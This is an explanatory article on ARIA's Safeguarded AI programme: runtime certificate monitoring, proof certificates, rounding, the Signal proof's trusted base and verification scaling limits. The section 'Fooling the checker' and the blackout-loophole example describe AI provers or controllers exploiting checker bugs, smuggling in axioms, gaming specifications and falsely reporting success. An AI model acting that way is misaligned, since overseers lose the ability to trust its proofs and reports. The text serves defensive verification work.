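Capucci and Myers also treat systems that follow differential equations. For these systems, a Lyapunov function plays the role that a supermartingale certificate plays for random ones. It falls as the system settles towards its resting point, but outside inputs can push it up. When parts disturb each other, each connection may use up some of the margin by which the functions fall. Capucci and Myers call the amount a connection uses its slack, and the slacks add up. If one connection uses 30% of the margin and another 40%, then 30% is left and the whole is still stable. The proof would fail if a third connection used another 40%.

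So far this theory has no software or experiments behind it. It also can't yet combine numerical bounds on probabilities, though Capucci and Myers hope to do this by extending it to supermartingale certificates. Adding up the risks isn't good enough for large systems. If each of 100 components can break its guarantee with probability 1 in 10,000, adding gives a bound of 1 in 100 on the chance that at least one does.

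### The bet on category theory

Both papers use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the ways they connect and combine. ARIA is backing it because circuits, Petri nets and many other models are diagrams of parts joined according to rules. Mathematicians could prove a rule for joining parts and then use it in every modelling language that fits the pattern, without proving it again for each one.

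Capucci and Myers's work partly supports this. Their general method covers deterministic machines and extends to machines with unknown or random transitions, but it doesn't cover the Lyapunov case, which needed a separate construction. The approach is also harder to adopt because few engineers know this mathematics. ARIA's call invited proposals from people who make educational videos and tutorials.

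ARIA has funded 22 projects in TA1.1. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least 11 were active and at least 7 had closed by late September 2026. Staton, Capucci and Myers each lead an active project. A University of Edinburgh project on the "core representation" underlying Safeguarded AI is among those that closed. Closure doesn't imply failure, because the first awards ran only until September 2025 and teams had to apply again for the second phase.

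That phase was due to deliver the single reference definition of the languages by September 2026. Late that month, ARIA still described the definition as an "intended output". This is only weak evidence of a delay, because ARIA had used the same wording in June.

### When the model doesn't fit the world

No formal model fits the real world exactly, so a proof about the model may not hold for the real system. For example, if the walk's upward probability were really 0.53, the chance of reaching 0 from 10 would be about 0.30, and the certified minimum of 0.45 would be false even though the checker had worked correctly.

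One response is to widen the class of models. A range from 0.51 to 0.60 includes 0.53, but it lowers the guaranteed probability of reaching 0 to less than 2%. Widening therefore works only when people know enough about the system to keep the range narrow.

A related reply is over-approximation, using a model that allows everything the real system can do and more. Such a model can be quite inaccurate as long as it errs on the side of allowing too much. For example, a battery model could let the capacity be anything from 60% to 100% of the official figure instead of predicting how the battery ages. This answers the complaint that models are never exact, but only measurements and engineering judgement can address the worry that the modellers have left something out.

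The backup controllers that ARIA favours also reduce how much the model has to predict. In the "black-box simplex" design described in the 2024 thesis, a verifier checks before each action by the main AI that the backup would very likely still be able to restore safety afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over at once. The backup can very likely recover from the current state, because the verifier checked this before approving the previous action. But the check relies on a model of how the grid will respond, so with a bad enough model the verifier could approve an action from which the backup can't recover.

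### Monitoring a certificate in use

The remaining option is to watch for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, from October 2026, presents a way to do this. A single rise in the danger score V doesn't show that the certificate is wrong, because the certificate only requires that V not rise on average. The monitor therefore places bets that V will rise more than the certificate allows, and treats large winnings as evidence against the certificate.

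In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves towards a target in tiny steps and, according to the model, slips backwards a quarter of the time. The monitor scores each slip as +3/4 and each forward step as −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. If the monitor stakes 40% of its wealth each time, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. If the robot really slips 35% of the time, the wealth tends to grow and reaches 20 times its starting value after roughly 130 steps on average.

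If the certificate's condition holds, the monitor's wealth never rises on average, so, like the gambler at the casino, the monitor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 times its starting wealth. Raising the alarm at that point limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, however long the run lasts and whatever betting strategy the monitor uses.

The strategy does affect how quickly the monitor finds real problems. The researchers compared monitors that weigh all past scores equally with monitors that give more weight to scores from similar states. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm after the researchers changed the behaviour of each of three control systems. Where at least half the runs led to an alarm, it also gives the median delay in observations. For the last system, a standard feedback controller, the change was to weaken its corrections.

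| Change to the system | Equal weights | More weight to similar states |
|---|---|---|
| Building: 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building: 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks: burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks: burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Feedback controller: 5% weaker | 19 | 16 |
| Feedback controller: 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

Across all 18 settings for these control systems, monitors that gave more weight to similar states raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for monitors that weighted all states equally. With neural certificates, the figures were 43% and 11%.

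These are good results for a first method, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate is valid. When the feedback controller was 5% weaker, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet most runs produced no alarm. The monitor also gets data only from states that the system visits, and a well-run grid rarely comes close to a blackout. Even a correct alarm could come too late if it took thousands of observations. The paper does not connect alarms to a protective response, which it leaves to future work.

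## What the checker verifies and what it takes on trust

A checker has to accept a system's certificate before the system runs and a monitor starts watching it. The certificate is a finite file that may have to cover infinitely many situations. In its 2024 thesis, ARIA planned to cover them in two layers. Logical rules would split the problem into finitely many cases, each confined to a bounded region, and a numerical or algebraic certificate would prove each case.

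Suppose a grid's repair queue can hold any number of faults. If no new faults arrive and the crew shortens the queue every hour until it is empty, the crew must eventually clear it, because a whole number can't keep falling without reaching zero. This proof by induction covers every queue length. Voltages vary continuously but within a limited range, so the prover can instead divide the range into, say, 20 intervals and supply a calculation for each.

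### Certificates that add inequalities

The simplest calculation shows that certain conditions can't all hold at once. Take these three:

x + y ≤ 1

x ≥ 1

y ≥ 1

The last two of the conditions x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 are the same as −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −1. The certificate is the instruction to add all three. Adding them cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no x and y can meet the conditions.

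Sometimes the prover has to multiply an inequality by a weight before adding it. If the first condition were x + 2y ≤ 2, the certificate would be the weights 1, 1 and 2, and the sum would again be 0 ≤ −1. The checker confirms that no weight is negative (a negative weight would reverse the inequality), adds the weighted inequalities and checks that the result is false. Farkas' lemma (1902) guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever finitely many linear inequalities cannot all be true.

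### A network with two units

Many neural networks consist of units that apply a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with two such units, for x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

To prove that the output is at most 1, the prover assumes that f(x) > 1 and looks for a contradiction. It can't add inequalities straight away, because relu isn't linear. But relu is linear on each side of 0, so the prover splits on the sign of x:

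- If x ≥ 0, the output is x, and the assumption becomes x > 1, or −x < −1. Adding x ≤ 1 gives 0 < 0.
- If x ≤ 0, the output is −x, and the assumption becomes −x > 1, or x < −1. Adding −x ≤ 1 gives 0 < 0.

Both branches are impossible, so the output never exceeds 1. The split and the weights for each branch make up a branch-and-bound certificate. The checker has to confirm that the branches cover every x, that each branch uses the right linear formula for each unit, and that the weighted sum in each branch gives a contradiction.

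The first of these checks would be easy to forget. For the network relu(x) + 2·relu(−x), the branch with x ≥ 0 works as before, but the output at x = −1 is 2. If the certificate left out the other branch, a checker that skipped this check would accept a false claim.

Bound propagation needs less computation. It works out a range for each unit, layer by layer. In the original network, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method puts their sum between 0 and 2. That's true but too weak to prove the claim, because the method ignores that the two units are never both positive. After the split, one unit is 0 in each branch, so bound propagation gives the limit of 1.

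### Other formats

ARIA's 2024 call suggested that the TA1.1 language should support at least two kinds of certificate and leave room for more. Its examples included proofs from SMT solvers, which are programs such as Z3 that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The table compares some of the formats.

| Certificate | What it contains | What the checker does |
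|---|---|---|
| SMT proof in Alethe format | Steps from the assumptions to a contradiction, each labelled with a rule from a fixed list | Confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by its rule |
| SMT proof in LFSC format | A proof that uses rules defined in a separate file | Confirms that the proof follows those rules, which people must trust or verify separately |
| Bound propagation | Lower and upper limits for the units of a network | Confirms that each layer's limits follow from the previous layer's |
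| Positivstellensatz certificate | Polynomials that rewrite an expression as a sum of terms that can't be negative | Multiplies everything out and compares the two sides |

For example, a Positivstellensatz certificate for the claim that x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4 could be this equation:

1/4 − x(1 − x) = (x − 1/2)²

Anyone can multiply out the right-hand side to confirm the equation, and a square is never negative.

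### Rounding

Solvers usually search with rounded numbers. A solver might return 0.49999 instead of 1/2 in the equation above, and then the two sides no longer match. The prover has to turn such numbers into exact fractions before the checker can accept them.

A checker that rounds is more dangerous, because it can accept a false claim. For example, the conditions y + z ≤ 0.3, y ≥ 0.1 and z ≥ 0.2 all hold when y = 0.1 and z = 0.2. But in the arithmetic that most computers use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A checker that used this arithmetic would add the inequalities, deduce that 0 is at most a tiny negative number, and conclude that the conditions contradict each other.

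Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues addressed this problem in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). Their checker reads certificates from Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. Marabou's earlier checker was written in C++, and users had to trust its code and its rounding. The new one runs in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic, so the team could also prove the checker correct. That proof includes a version of Farkas' lemma for neural networks.

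A proof checked in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network if that network rounds. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Engineers can leave a margin for rounding. For example, if they prove that the exact output is at most 0.99 and that rounding changes it by at most 0.01, the deployed output is at most 1.

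ARIA's 2024 thesis proposed, only as a stretch goal, software that would turn a verified network into a program with high assurance of computing exactly the verified function. The proof can also stop applying to the deployed system if someone simply retrains the network and keeps using the old certificate. ARIA's 2026 thesis says that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

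### What the Signal proof rests on

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee its claim, including the checker, the axioms, the model and the specification. A recent proof about the messaging service Signal illustrates how large it can be.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, Signal's encryption library. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checked them. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for what each processor instruction does, which people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of proof per trusted line. The analysed code was 560 kilobytes, according to *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую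 проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026), or more than 11 lines of proof per byte.

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* describes a four-week project. Researchers and several AI models first wrote Signal's security goals as formal specifications, and people reviewed every one. The AI agents then proved ten theorems, including one on forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if a key leaks later.

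The team also put two old bugs back into test copies of the program, and the agents proved that each copy broke a security theorem. This was a sensible test of the specifications, because a specification that was too weak might have allowed the bugs.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team verified only a small command-line program linked with libsignal. The proofs leave out Signal's phone apps, group chats, key generation and leaks through timing or power use. They also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are secure, so an advance in codebreaking could expose messages without making any of the theorems false.

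Still, the team verified the compiled program, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The proofs for seL4, a verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), also cover its compiled code. For a grid controller, the equivalent would be a proof about the neural network as it runs on its chip, including rounding.

### When the specification is wrong

A valid proof can still establish the wrong property. Suppose a specification defines a blackout as a loss of power to more than 10,000 homes. A controller could then cut off 9,999 homes every evening without causing a blackout by that definition. A more capable controller is more likely to find such a loophole if using it improves its score.

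*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the same point about software. A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The essay adds that overall security still has holes even if an individual module, in some sense, has none.

Nora Ammann largely accepts this in ARIA's 2026 thesis. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to understand and audit these carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the blackout rule, such a tool might show the auditor the controller that cuts off 9,999 homes, so that the auditor can decide whether that is acceptable.

 

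For software, the amount of auditing looks manageable. Someone who reviewed 100 lines an hour could read Signal's 26,000 trusted lines in about seven working weeks, and the rules for processor instructions can be reused for other programs on the same kind of chip. But a reviewer who reads every line may still miss what has been left out. For a grid, operators, customers and regulators may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a checker can't resolve that disagreement.

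### Fooling the checker

A prover that can't find a real proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. This worry is realistic because AI agents sometimes bypass weak checks and then report success. A very capable prover could also find bugs that no human tester would.

Keeping the checker small reduces the risk of accepting a false proof, and so does using several checkers. Lean (2026) lists independent versions of its kernel, written in different programming languages, and anyone can build and submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. To get a false proof past all of them, a prover would have to exploit a flaw in every kernel with the same proof.

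Extra kernels don't help if the prover changes the axioms or definitions. It could add "the grid is safe" as an axiom, or redefine "safe" so that the theorem looks the same but means something weaker. Every kernel would then correctly accept a proof that doesn't show the grid is safe. The people running the check must therefore fix the permitted axioms and definitions beforehand. In AlphaProof Code, Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

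With these precautions, a flaw in the checker seems a smaller risk than a flaw in the specification. Programmers can test, rewrite and formally verify a checker, and every later certificate benefits from that work, but each new application needs its own specification.

### Whether proofs will scale

For software, ARIA's bet that AI can take over writing proofs is going well. In a discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a supporter of formal verification cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The Signal proof suggests that the experts' forecast wasn't overoptimistic.

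Verification costs have also become reasonable. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated few dollars per line of verified code. At that price, verifying a 100,000-line program would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Most of the proofs were short, and only 14 exceeded 500 lines. Failed proof attempts can also be useful. While trying to prove properties of open-source libraries, Anthropic's Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

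Physical systems are harder for reasons that faster proof writing doesn't remove. Engineers design a chip to follow a written description of its instructions, and they can test whether it does. Nobody has such a description of the weather or electricity demand. Programmers also usually have a reason for each part of their code, which a proof can follow, whereas training a neural network produces millions of numbers without such reasons.

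Splitting into cases is a particular problem for large networks. If 30 units could each be positive or negative, a branch-and-bound proof may need 2³⁰ branches, more than a billion. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* cites improvements that make the search 25 to 80 times faster on standard image benchmarks. In the worst case, though, each additional unit doubles the work, so an 80-fold speedup allows only about six more units in the same time.

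The ACAS Xu networks, which are designed to help aircraft avoid collisions and are a common test case for verification, each have 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. ARIA's target of 100 million parameters is roughly 7,500 times larger. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because a verifier doesn't need to consider separate cases for units whose input never changes sign in the region of interest. A large network with few units that might change sign could therefore be easier to verify than a small one with many.

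A better prover may not be enough, because some safe networks may have no short certificate in any format. A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but if NP and coNP differ, as is widely conjectured, proving that no bad input exists can require an enormously long certificate. This limit concerns the worst case, and engineers can choose networks that are easier to verify. That is a good argument for small backup controllers and for the training methods that ARIA had planned to fund in the area it cancelled.

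ARIA suggests neural certificates for systems where nobody can write a proof by hand. Proving that a neural certificate's conditions hold may require a case split for every uncertain unit in both the controller and the certificate. To keep the checker small, the prover has to supply this proof along with the certificate, and the proof could be much longer than the certificate network.
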